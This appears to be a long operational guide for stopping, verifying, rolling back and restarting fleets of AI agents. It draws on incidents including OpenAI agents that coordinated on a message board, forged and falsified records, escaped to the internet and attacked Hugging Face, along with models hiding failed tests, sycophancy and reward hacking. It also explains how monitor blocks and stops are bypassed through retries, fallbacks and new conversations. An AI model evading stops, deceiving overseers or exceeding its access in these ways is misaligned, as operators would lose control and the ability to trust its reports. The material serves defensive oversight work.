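An operator who sends orders as messages also has to prevent agents from forging them. Anyone could post under any name on the July message board. On July 13, one agent accidentally posted as another and triggered an action it hadn't intended. Agents then began cryptographically signing important messages. By the end of that day, at least 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent, however, apparently acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

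A forged order to resume is more dangerous than a forged order to stop, because it can restart copies that had already stopped, while a forged stop wastes some work. During the attack, one agent paused because it doubted that its actions were authorised, then continued after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The operator should therefore send both orders through a channel that agents can't write to, and require stronger proof for resuming.

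### Why silence is not proof

Activity on the July message board fell sharply on July 12. Wijk and colleagues found that a large fraction of the agents stopped running at about 01:30 UTC, including all eleven that they had ranked as the attack's main coordinators. They suspected that an outside process had killed these agents but couldn't determine the cause. The remaining agents continued, and on July 13 another agent became an important coordinator. After that date, another group rediscovered the board and sent many more signed messages.

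An agent can also stop sending traffic because it is waiting. When Hugging Face cut off access on July 13, one agent received an error that usually means a service is overloaded, so it decided to wait for the service to recover. Hugging Face would have seen that agent's traffic stop, but the agent was still running and planned to try again.

How long an operator has to watch depends on how often a copy normally does something visible. Suppose a copy sends requests at random times with an average gap of *g*. The probability that it stays silent for a time *t* while still running is

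e^(−*t*/*g*)

This falls to 5% when *t* is about three times *g*.

| Average gap between requests | Silence after which 95% of running copies would have shown themselves |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 30 seconds |
| 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 1 hour | 3 hours |
| 2 days | 6 days |

If 50 surviving copies each send a request once an hour on average, two or three will probably still have sent none after three hours. A model version that receives a request every two days could easily go unnoticed for most of a week. The formula doesn't apply to a copy that is asleep until a scheduled time, so the operator has to check timers separately.

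### Comparing independent records

Each of an operator's records can miss survivors, but they tend to miss different ones.

| Record | How a survivor appears | What the record can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler's list | A job still marked as running | Jobs started by hand, background processes and machines out of contact |
| Inference traffic | A request to the model | Copies waiting for a tool, and copies using another provider's model |
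| Network traffic | A connection from a machine that should be idle | Work inside a sandbox, and the source of traffic that passes through a shared proxy |
| Tool logs | A new call under a stopped copy's identity | Tools outside the gateway, and calls whose records an agent has falsified |

These records are most useful when they disagree. If the scheduler lists no running jobs but the model gateway is receiving 12 requests a minute, some copies aren't on the scheduler's list. If the scheduler lists 40 running jobs but none has contacted the model for an hour, the jobs may be waiting for tools or the list may be out of date, so someone has to check the machines. For copies on customers' own machines, the developer may have only the inference traffic as evidence.

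Refused requests are particularly good evidence that a copy is still running. Its harness will often keep trying to reach the model, and each attempt identifies a running copy. An operator should therefore leave the gateway on and have it log refusals, since turning it off would end this record. Failed logins with revoked credentials should be logged too, because they show that something is still trying to use them.

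The operator also has to consider who could have changed the logs. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 7% of the transcripts they examined contained tool records that agents had falsified. All the cases they found were small tests and easy to recognise, but they couldn't rule out having missed subtler ones. Agents could also have altered the message board before OpenAI copied it on July 20, because they had already gained administrator access to the cluster running it. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had changed the board in any important way, but they couldn't check because they had no access to transcripts from that period.

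To test how complete their set of transcripts was, the investigators took a random sample of 100 messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From this they concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity. An operator can run a similar check after a stop by tracing a sample of recent file changes, payments or logins to copies on the list. Any action that can't be traced may have come from an unknown copy.

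Signs of known misbehaviour are a poor starting point for finding the copies that are still running. OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. A later, simpler search for agents that had used the message board produced 1,196. A stop list built from the first search would have missed most of the agents involved.

AI agents used to compare the records can make mistakes that people don't notice. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and it took them some time to notice that one of its agents had left out a large amount of data while preparing a chart. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. An ordinary program can match copy numbers across lists, and any task that needs a model's judgement should go to a different model from the one being stopped.

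### What a sample can show

A thorough check means inspecting the machine itself instead of relying on its reported status. If this takes two minutes per copy, checking 5,000 copies takes about 167 hours of staff time, while checking 300 takes 10 hours.

Suppose an operator picks 300 of the 5,000 copies at random and finds that all have stopped. Let *p* be the share of the fleet still running. The probability of finding no survivors in the sample is approximately

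(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

If a random sample of 300 out of 5,000 copies includes none that are still running, the 95% upper bound on the share still running is about 1%, or 50 copies. If more than 50 were still running, the sample would have included at least one of them more than 95% of the time. A shortcut for estimating this bound when none are found is to divide 3 by the number of copies checked, which gives 3/300 = 1%.

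The shortcut slightly overstates the bound because the operator doesn't check any copy twice. The table uses the exact calculation.

| Copies checked, all stopped | 95% upper bound on copies still running |
|---|---|
| 300 | 48 |
| 1,000 | 13 |
| 2,250 | 5 |
| 4,750 | 1 |

Sampling is good for detecting a widespread failure but poor for proving that no copies are still running. To have a 95% chance of catching a single survivor, the operator has to check 95% of the fleet. Sampling is also a bad way to check the copies that prompted the stop. If 40 misbehaving copies had all survived, a random sample of 300 would miss every one of them about 8% of the time. It is better to check those 40 individually and sample the rest.

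The sample also has to be random. If 500 copies in one cluster never received the order, a random sample of 300 would include about 30 of them, but a sample taken from the other clusters would include none. If the operator finds even one copy still running, they should look for the cause before checking more copies, because the same cause may have kept others running too.

### Estimating the copies on no list

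An operator can't learn about copies missing from a list by sampling that list. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and then checking how many fish in a second catch are marked. An operator can do the same with two lists of the copies that were running when the stop order went out, by checking how many copies on the second list are also on the first.

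Suppose the scheduler lists 4,800 copies, the model gateway lists 4,900, and 4,750 appear on both. The scheduler's list therefore includes 4,750 of the gateway's 4,900 copies, or 96.9%. If it includes the same share of the whole fleet, the total is

4,800 × 4,900 / 4,750 ≈ 4,952

The two lists together contain 4,950 different copies, so the estimate suggests that only about two copies are on neither.

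This works only if copies missing from the first list are no more likely than the rest to be missing from the second. Suppose researchers started 200 more copies by hand without registering them, and both lists leave out unregistered copies. The lists wouldn't change, so the estimate would still be 4,952, while the real total would be about 5,150. A rarely used checkpoint could cause the same error if it has no current job in the scheduler and sent no requests during the period the gateway's list covers.

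Differences in naming raise the estimate instead. If 50 of the copies on both lists appear under different names, the apparent overlap falls to 4,700 and the estimate rises to about 5,004. The operator would then look for more than 50 copies that don't exist.

CrowdStrike's faulty update shows how a check can share the error it is supposed to catch. The company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the definition of a new rule type listed 21 inputs, but the program on customers' machines supplied only 20. The software that checked the rules before release used the same definition, so it expected 21 inputs and approved the update.

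An operator should therefore choose lists that come from different sources. The scheduler's list and a billing report based on the scheduler's records would agree almost perfectly, but that would be little evidence that the list is complete. The operator can learn more by comparing the scheduler's list with the processes found on each machine, or with the servers whose chips are drawing power. If the 200 unregistered copies are running on the operator's own machines, a search of those machines can find them even though the scheduler has no record of them.

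## Copies run by customers and cloud resellers

A developer can search its own machines for surviving copies, but not a customer's. Suppose an accounting firm runs 300 copies of an agent that matches invoices to payments. The firm wrote the harness and rents the machines, while the developer runs only the model. The copies log in to the firm's database and bank with the firm's passwords.

The developer can refuse the copies' requests, cancel the firm's API key or close its account. Any of these halts a copy at its next step, but the developer can't control the firm's processes, passwords or scheduled jobs, or recall a payment file that a copy has already sent to the bank.

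The developer also learns little about the result. Its records hold the model's tool calls and whatever the harness sent back. If the model issued a payment call and no further request arrived, only the firm can check with its bank whether the money went out. On Amazon Bedrock the developer may know even less because, according to AWS (2026), the service keeps customers' data within AWS.

### What OpenAI's monitoring stops

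OpenAI monitors requests from agents on customers' systems to try to catch misbehavior. The monitoring covers its Astra models and looks for agents that may have misread their instructions while handling sensitive data or making destructive changes, according to OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* What happens after it finds one depends on how the customer's program sends the conversation, according to OpenAI's developer guide.

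| How the program calls the model | Does this system monitor it? | What happens if the system finds a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Responses API with persisted reasoning, WebSockets or OpenAI's compaction | Yes | OpenAI can block the rest of the conversation, and can send an alert |
| Responses API with none of these | Yes | OpenAI can send an alert, but the conversation continues |
| Chat Completions API | No | Nothing from this system, though other safety checks apply |

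OpenAI offers its models through two interfaces, the Responses API and the Chat Completions API. Persisted reasoning carries the model's earlier reasoning into the next request, WebSockets keep one connection open, and compaction shortens a long conversation to fit the model's context window. With any of these features, OpenAI can recognise that a request continues an earlier conversation and block it. A customer who sets up alerts but uses none of these features will be told about a problem while the agent keeps running.

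When OpenAI blocks a request before the output begins, the program that sent it receives HTTP error 403 ("forbidden"), with the type `invalid_request_error` and the code `misalignment_policy_violation`. OpenAI tells developers to check for that code rather than the wording of the message. The error can also occur partway through an answer, so a program that reads the output as it arrives has to keep checking for it.

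The customer's program then has three things to do:

1. Stop carrying out actions for that conversation, and don't retry it automatically.
2. Save the identifiers of the request and response, the tool calls and the program's own records.
3. Show the error to the person responsible for the task, who reviews the agent's actions and any changes already made.

The first step is the most urgent because OpenAI's refusal doesn't cancel actions the model has already requested. If the model has asked for 50 deletions and the harness has carried out 10, the other 40 are still in the harness's queue.

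OpenAI sends each alert as a short message, called a webhook, to a server that the customer runs. The message contains only an identifier, which the customer's server uses to fetch the details, including which request and response to look for. The customer has to set this up for each API project and won't get alerts from any project it misses. Alerts about agents that staff use through a ChatGPT workspace need another webhook, which only the workspace's owner can create. An alert may not include a reason, and OpenAI warns that the alerts don't form a complete history.

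### Why a recorded pause is not a stop

Each alert has a `request_paused` field. If it is true, OpenAI has registered a block. OpenAI warns that this doesn't confirm that execution stopped or that anyone reversed what the agent had already done.

Suppose a copy tells its harness at 10:00 to run a 40-minute script that deletes old customer records. The monitor flags the request at 10:02, OpenAI registers the block, and the customer's alert correctly shows `request_paused` as true. But the script keeps deleting records for another 38 minutes, because the harness doesn't call the model again and get the 403 error until the script ends at 10:40.

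The evidence that a copy has stopped is therefore in the customer's own systems, and OpenAI tells customers to check their task state and tool records. It would be better if the alert triggered the customer's own stop, which ends the running script and empties the queue. In the example, that could have saved most of the records.

### Retries and fallback models

Customers write their programs to survive failures, which are common. The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026) reports that OpenAI's status page listed about 166 incidents in nine months. A well-built harness retries a failed request and switches to another model if the retry fails. A stop at the API looks much like an outage, so the same code can keep the agent running despite the stop.

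Repeating a refused request is mostly a nuisance. In Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), AWS's software toolkit automatically tried a failing call three times. If the harness also tries three times, and so does the job queue above it, one refused call becomes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests, and 5,000 copies would send 135,000. They all fail while the refusal lasts, but any copy still trying when the provider restores access will resume its work without anyone deciding that it should.

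The problem is more serious if the program restarts the whole task. OpenAI's block applies to a conversation, and a new conversation with the same instructions probably doesn't count as a continuation. The agent then starts over, and the monitor has to catch it again. If that takes five minutes each time and the queue allows five attempts, the agent gets 25 minutes to act instead of five.

A fallback can hand the task and its conversation to a model that the stop doesn't cover, and a different provider won't know that anyone stopped the agent. The new model can also run in the same harness. LiteLLM, which makes a gateway for many companies' models, says AWS lists Claude Code as a supported harness for Amazon's Ergo-1.0 through LiteLLM's proxy. If Anthropic refused to serve a Claude model, that would not stop a Claude Code session that a customer had set up to use Ergo-1.0 instead.

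Some fallbacks are welcome, however. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June, devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public, a US government order* advised developers to switch to Opus 4.8 or Sonnet 4.6, and to name the exact model in each request so that a silent fallback couldn't reroute their traffic. Since July, when Fable 5's safety classifiers block a request, Anthropic has sent it to Opus 4.8 and notified the user. Another model can take over in these cases because the objection is only to a particular model doing the work. It should not take over a conversation that a monitor stopped because the agent may be deleting the wrong records, since the objection there is to the work itself.

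The program can follow this distinction only if it treats different errors differently.

| What the harness receives | Likely meaning | Try again? | Switch models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error 503 | The provider's service is failing | Yes, after a wait | Yes |
| Error 404 for a model that worked an hour ago | The provider has withdrawn the model | No | Yes, if another model is good enough for the task |
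| A refusal by a safety classifier | The request or the output looked dangerous | No | Only in the way the provider has approved |
| Error 403 with OpenAI's misalignment code | The monitor has stopped this conversation | No | No, until a person has reviewed the work |

AWS tells customers that Fable 5 refuses materially more often than earlier Claude models and that their programs should treat a refusal as a primary response. AWS doesn't charge for a request that the classifiers block before the model starts, but if they block it later, AWS charges for the output already produced, so retrying such requests costs money.

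Circuit breakers, which stop sending requests after several failures, are a common remedy for useless retries. PulseAugur's *Anthropic suspends Claude Fable 5 over US export control directive* recommends combining them with fallback routes. That is good advice when a model is withdrawn, but after a misalignment stop the fallback would move the copy to another model. A company that sends all its agents' requests through one gateway can avoid this by recording that the task was stopped. The gateway would then refuse requests for that task to any model.

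### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 Anthropic had to stop two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, everywhere at once, including on other companies' clouds. It had released both on June 9. They share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners for defensive security work.

Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, then found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it on June 11 (Herrera and Nolan 2026, *The week that changed AI*). The next day the government demanded that Anthropic fix the problem or remove the models.

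Accounts differ on how much warning Anthropic had. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source at Anthropic says the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes and didn't explain the threat. An official says the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. If the official is right, Anthropic had much of the day to prepare.

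All times in the table are Eastern, on June 12.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 1:00 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to the Anthropic source |
| About 2:30 p.m. | The 90 minutes run out with the models still available |
| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the written directive |
| 8:50 p.m. | Anthropic's status page announces the suspension |
| 9:26 p.m. | AWS announces that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions |
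| By about 10:00 p.m. | Users have lost access to Fable 5 |

The two announcement times come from copies of the notices in IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) and *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), assuming both use UTC. These times show when the companies told customers, but requests may have begun to fail earlier or later.

Anthropic's announcement came about three and a half hours after the written order. Technical delay is unlikely to explain most of that gap, since a gateway can block requests for a model within seconds or minutes. Axios reports that Anthropic's executives were arguing with the administration after it told them about the export rules. AWS's notice came 36 minutes after Anthropic's. That is a reasonable guess at the delay added by involving a second company, though Anthropic may have asked AWS to act before posting its own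 notice.

### Why a limit on some users became a shutdown for all

The directive covered foreign nationals wherever they were, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. US export rules treat giving a foreign national access to controlled technology as an export, even if that person is in the United States. Herrera and Nolan report that the letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required government approval before any such access and threatened civil and criminal penalties.

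Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company suspended everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Resale makes verification harder because an API key identifies only the account that pays for the requests, and a company such as GitHub may have many thousands of users behind its account. Anthropic would have had to ask every business customer to check its own users, then trust the answers.

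Mythos 5 had a much smaller group of users, whose identities were better known. On June 26 the government approved access for a set of US organisations, and Anthropic restored their access while Fable 5 was still unavailable. A provider can apply a narrow order only if it already holds the information the order depends on. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* accordingly advises AI developers and their customers to consider internal controls for establishing users' nationality. But collecting every user's nationality in case of a future order would be intrusive, and the next order might depend on different information.

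### What customers lost, and how access came back

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes Fable 5 as a commercial model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". GitHub (2026) suspended the model throughout its coding assistant, Copilot, which had offered it in code editors, on the command line, in a mobile app and to a cloud agent. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5 for every enterprise* (2026) reports that running sessions began to fail, while new requests silently fell back to another model.

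Security teams lost work they couldn't easily move. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, told Bloomberg Government (*Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, 2026) that many companies had been using Mythos to find flaws and test their defences. She also warned that a blunt restriction could push people towards workarounds in less transparent channels. On June 14 more than a hundred security and technology executives asked the government to lift the ban, arguing that it had taken the best models away from defenders.

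It is doubtful how much danger the withdrawal removed, because stopping agents by model name removes an ability only if the fallback model lacks it. Anthropic later tested the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report and found that other models, including Opus 4.8, could identify them too. Every model it tried, including the small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the report's one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if the result is right, customers whose agents fell back to Opus 4.8 kept the ability the government was worried about.

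By the time the government lifted the controls on June 30, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The outage lasted about 18 days. Anthropic restored access on its own services first and promised to re-enable it on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry as quickly as possible.

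At 15:50 Japanese time that day, or 2:50 a.m. Eastern, Classmethod, a Japanese cloud consultancy, found Fable 5 already working on Bedrock through a route that serves US regions. A global route returned errors. In all five regions tested, a separate interface returned a message that the model didn't exist. The tests show that a single reseller can offer several ways to reach one model. They don't prove that AWS was still restoring the routes that failed, because one error concerned a data-retention setting and Classmethod had not tried the separate interface before the suspension. AWS listed the model in two regions before the suspension and in five afterwards, so an order to withdraw it again would have to cover more regions.

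### A fix is slower than a withdrawal

The three bugs that degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025 show how long it can take to correct a faulty model service instead of switching it off. One of them sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer conversations. Anthropic began deploying the correction for this bug on September 4, and a reposted translation of its postmortem (Anthropic, 2026) gives the date by which the correction was complete on each platform.

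| Platform | Routing fix complete by | Days after deployment began | Did the other two bugs affect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own | September 16 | 12 | Yes |
| Google Vertex AI | September 16 | 12 | No |
| Amazon Bedrock | September 18 | 14 | No |

Anthropic needed 12 days on its own platform, so most of the delay had nothing to do with resale. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), Anthropic has to check any infrastructure change on all its platforms and configurations. Undoing a change was quicker. Anthropic reversed the second bug, a faulty setting that put stray Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, on September 2, eight days after introducing it.

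The two extra days on Bedrock are weak evidence of how fast Amazon and Anthropic could act in an emergency, because the misrouting wasn't urgent on either platform. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and affected less than 0.0004% on Vertex AI. At the peak rate, a Bedrock customer sending 100,000 requests a day would have had at most 360 more misrouted in those two days.

The average understates the problem for agents because the routing was "sticky". Once a wrong server had handled a request, later requests in the same conversation were likely to go there too. A long-running copy could spend much of its task on the faulty service while other copies were unaffected. About 30% of the Claude Code users active in that period had at least one message misrouted.

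A developer's announcements can also mislead a reseller's customers. On September 9, *Model output quality* (2025), an entry on Anthropic's status page, said that Anthropic had rolled out a fix and that the routing problem had ended on September 4. By the postmortem's dates, the rollout took until about September 16 even on Anthropic's own platform. The entry marked the whole incident as resolved on September 17, possibly before the work on Bedrock was complete, and listed only Anthropic's own services as affected. A Bedrock customer who restarted agents because of the entry might have done so too early.

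In June 2026, by contrast, AWS announced the withdrawal within about four hours of the government's order. A refusal is the same simple change on every kind of chip, whereas a correction has to work on each of them. If copies are doing harm through several resellers, the developer should ask all of them to refuse the model immediately and prepare the correction while the model is off. It should also get each reseller to confirm separately which regions and routes it has closed.

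### Openly released weights

A developer that has published a model's weights can shut down its own copies and delete its own file. It can also ask hosting sites to remove their copies of the file, ask cloud companies to stop serving the model, and publish a warning and a corrected version. Stopping copies outside its own servers depends on other people agreeing to act.

Nobody can recall a file from people who have already downloaded it. In November 2026 Willison wrote about running Qwen 3.8 27B, a model with 27 billion learned numbers, on a laptop. Home users commonly store each number in half a byte, so the model takes up about 13.5 gigabytes and fits on a cheap memory stick. The developer cannot stop a model on someone's laptop by refusing requests or letting a lease expire. Withdrawing the licence would not switch the model off either, and some common licences, such as Apache 2.0, are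 expressly irrevocable.

A partial recall can still be worthwhile. Suppose ten hosting companies handle 80% of a model's use, and the other 20% runs on private machines. If all ten agree to stop, use falls by 80% at first, and many ordinary customers will switch to a different model. Customers with the strongest reasons to keep using the recalled model can download it from someone else and run it themselves. The developer can't count them because it has no list of the copies and receives no traffic from them.

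Anyone can also train the published weights further and release the result under a new name, and a host that removes the original may keep serving the derivative. The developer could search hosting sites for files that resemble its own and report them, but it would find only the public ones. It therefore has to decide before publication whether it could accept never being able to stop the model, because it will have no new way to do so if it later discovers that the model is dangerous.

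## Returning to an earlier model and restarting

Most operators who stop a fleet want it working again soon, often on an earlier version of the model. Rolling back replaces only the model, so the operator still has to repair what the agents did to files, accounts or bookings.

### Rolling back step by step

Suppose an operator runs 5,000 copies on version 8 of a model and finds that version 8 hides failed software tests from its users. Going back to version 7 takes four steps:

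1. Choose a known good version. Version 7 is older, but that doesn't make it good. The operator runs it on the cases in which version 8 misbehaved, and tries version 6 if version 7 misbehaves too.
2. Load it. The inference servers have to read the old weights into memory. If there are 100 servers, each takes ten minutes, and the operator reloads ten at a time, this takes 100 minutes and costs a tenth of the capacity meanwhile.
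3. Move the traffic in stages. The model gateway sends a small share of requests to version 7, and the operator checks the results before raising the share.
4. Deal with the sessions that began under version 8.

The first step can be difficult if a fault develops gradually. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that a model in training, Mythos Preview, was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model was also adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company discarded three days of training and resumed from a checkpoint saved before the model had learned these habits. Anthropic also changed the training environments, because the model could otherwise have learned them again. A habit may be faintly present before anyone notices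 it, so it is safer to go back somewhat further than the last checkpoint that looks clean.

In the third step, the operator chooses whether to pause the copies still waiting to move or let them keep running. Suppose the operator of 5,000 copies moves 5% immediately, another 20% after half an hour and the rest half an hour later. The waiting copies account for 4,750 × 0.5 + 3,750 × 0.5 = 4,250 copy-hours. The faulty model does that much work if they keep running, and the fleet loses that much work if the operator pauses them. Pausing is the obvious choice when agents are damaging other people's systems. When a fault is merely unpleasant, it can be reasonable to keep the service running, as OpenAI did in 2025.

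### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The date comes from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | OpenAI starts releasing the update |
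| Friday, April 25 | The release is complete |
| Sunday, April 27 | OpenAI concludes that the model's behaviour is not acceptable, and changes the system prompt late that night |
| Monday, April 28 | OpenAI starts a full rollback to the previous version |
| About 24 hours later | The rollback is complete |

The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. OpenAI quickly reduced much of the harm by changing this prompt, which didn't require loading different weights. The rollback took about a day because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems.

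Changing the prompt first made sense for a chatbot, because it made the slower rollback less urgent. A prompt change is a weaker stopgap for agents that are already ignoring instructions, because it works only as far as the model follows it. If such agents can use tools, the operator should pause them throughout the rollback.

OpenAI's tests were also little help in choosing a version. Its standard evaluations had looked good and users in a small trial had liked the update, although some expert testers felt the model was slightly off. None of the tests required before release measured sycophancy, so rerunning them on the previous version would have shown little about whether it was any better. The best evidence for the previous version was that people had already been using it. OpenAI has since said it will test for sycophancy before a release and block launches over behaviour problems.

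### What old sessions bring with them

An operator can do three things with a session that began under the withdrawn version.

| Choice | What happens | When it is suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Let it finish on the newer version | The withdrawn model keeps working until the session ends | The fault is mild and sessions are short |
| Switch it to the older version and keep the conversation | The older model continues from the newer one's plans and conclusions | The fault was technical, such as slow replies |
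| End it and start again from a clean summary | The copy loses its reasoning and perhaps some work | The fault was in the model's behaviour |

The first choice can take a long time. If sessions have four hours left on average and end at random, about 249 of the 5,000 will still be using version 8 after 12 hours.

The second choice is risky because a model bases each step on the text it receives. If a conversation shows an assistant hiding three failed tests and planning to hide a fourth, version 7 may well follow the plan, even if it would never have started hiding failed tests itself. Saved memories and notes can have the same effect in new sessions. Version 8 may have recorded that a user "prefers not to hear about failures", or used a code comment to tell later agents to skip a test.

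There is some evidence that a restored model can pick up the habits of the model it replaces. OpenAI found that users' saved memories made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI also reported that in the July attack on Hugging Face, agents influenced each other's reasoning through their messages and sometimes adopted each other's goals. Neither case shows how often a restored model picks up old habits, so an operator would have to test it.

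One way to test whether the saved text is causing the problem is to run version 7 on 300 tasks with the text and on the same 300 without it. If version 7 hides a failure in 15 tasks with the text and in 3 without, the text probably causes most of the problem.

An ordinary program can write the clean summary from the tool logs. The summary lists the task, the files changed, the requests sent and any action whose outcome is unknown. It leaves out the withdrawn model's reasoning. The operator should also set aside every memory and note written since version 8 went into service, and restore only those that someone has checked.

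### Models made from the withdrawn one

Rolling back a model has no effect on models that developers have already made from it. They make some by fine-tuning, which is training the original weights further for a particular job. They make others by distillation, which is training a different model, usually a smaller one, on the original's answers.

Suppose a company has made four models during this period:

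| Model | Likely to have the fault? | What to do at first |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned from version 7 | Probably not | Keep it running and test it soon |
| Fine-tuned from version 8 | Probably, though the extra training may have weakened or strengthened it | Pause it until it passes the tests |
| Distilled from version 8's answers | Possibly, depending on which answers the company used | Pause it if it has tools, and search its training data |
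| Trained separately in the same environments as version 8 | Possibly | Test it before its next release |

The smaller model distilled from version 8 contains none of its weights, but it may still have learned to hide failures. If version 8 hid a failure in 2% of a million training answers, the smaller model was trained on 20,000 examples of it. Going back to version 7 as the teacher would fix only later training.

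The last model is the easiest to overlook, because a register of which model came from which would show no connection. Anthropic's research suggests it should be checked. Anthropic deliberately trained a large model in 80 real training environments that rewarded cheating. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own scoring. Neither the model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. The fault came from the environments, so any model trained in them could develop it.

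In July 2026, OpenAI stopped both its research model and the model's derivatives. Stopping both is a good default when the source of the fault is not yet known. A customer's fine-tuned model is harder to deal with, because the customer may have no version based on the older model to go back to.

### Knight Capital and fleets of mixed versions

On August 1, 2012, a rollback at the American stockbroker Knight Capital spread a fault to servers that had been working properly. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates stock trading, investigated the incident. Its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes a program, running on eight servers, that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges.

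Knight had updated the program for a new trading scheme that began that day. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order. A "yes" marked an order as part of the new scheme on servers with the new code, but on servers with the old code it switched on Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg used a counter to detect when an order was complete. Knight had moved that counter in 2005 and had not tested the function again.

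When Knight installed the update in late July, a technician missed one server. No second person reviewed the work, and Knight had no written rule requiring a review. Before the market opened on August 1, an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning Power Peg. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

Seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth sent smaller orders for each customer order without stopping. While staff looked for the cause, the program stayed connected to the market. In one attempt at a fix, they removed the new code from the seven working servers. Orders carrying the flag kept arriving, so those servers started running Power Peg too.

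In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and Knight eventually lost more than $460 million. It is unclear how much of this came after the rollback.

Staff had reason to suspect the new code, because the trouble had begun on the first day of using it. But removing it made sense only if all eight servers were running the same code, which staff had not checked. They also left the orders unchanged, so after the rollback the flag no longer had its intended meaning on any server. The SEC concluded that a simple second check could have prevented the event, and that staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

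When a fleet may contain mixed versions, the operator should stop new work from reaching it and check what each machine is running before changing any versions. The operator should then restore a combination of model, harness, settings and task format that has been tested together.

The operator of an agent fleet could easily repeat Knight's mistake. Suppose the harness for version 8 marks a task "auto" to let the agent choose its own tools, but in the older harness "auto" meant that no human approval was needed. If the operator rolls back the harness and leaves the queue as it is, every task marked "auto" will run without human approval.

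An update to a large fleet will also almost certainly miss some machines. If it misses one machine in a thousand, it has a 99% chance of reaching every machine in a group of eight. In a group of 5,000, it will miss about five, and the chance that it misses none is under 1%. The operator should therefore collect from each machine a fingerprint (a short number calculated from the files) of the weights and code it has loaded, because the installation record shows only what somebody meant to install.

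### The restart of July 2026

OpenAI had its own failed restart a few days before the attack on Hugging Face. The package server that its agents used to install software had gone down late on July 4 after days of heavy agent activity. The times below come from OpenAI and are in UTC.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| July 5, 19:50 | While recovering the server, responders find unusual activity and open a security incident |
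| July 6, 01:16 | A rebuilt server comes online |
| July 6, 12:56 | Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server fail |
| July 7 | Cyber evaluations resume |
| July 8, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again |
| July 8, 16:01 | Agents write the first message on a new message board |

Rebuilding the server took less than five and a half hours, and the agents were back on the internet within two days of the rebuild. Responders had closed the weaknesses they knew about. The three failed attempts on July 6 were a sign that something was still trying to get out, though they could also have reassured responders that the repair was working.

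Even with the repair, stuck agents had as much reason as before to look for help elsewhere, because OpenAI restarted the evaluation with the same kind of tasks. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. Those 198 were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

The model had also learned from the earlier lapse. According to OpenAI, the research model was in training while agents had the first message board and unintended internet access. Rebuilding the server deleted the old messages but did not change the model's weights.

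Others at OpenAI already had some of the information that the leaders of the response lacked. An internal team had seen an agent using the message board in late May. On June 27, responders investigating an alert linked it to ExploitGym agents using the server to exchange messages, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI has acknowledged that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

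The restart was also large. Wijk and colleagues found that more than 50 agents joined the main new board within a few hours of its first message and sent over a thousand messages. OpenAI launched further batches on July 10 and 11, and many of those agents joined too. If OpenAI had required the first batch to run for two days without unexpected messages before starting any more, that batch would have failed the test on July 8, before the later batches started and three days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

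### Restarting one workload at a time

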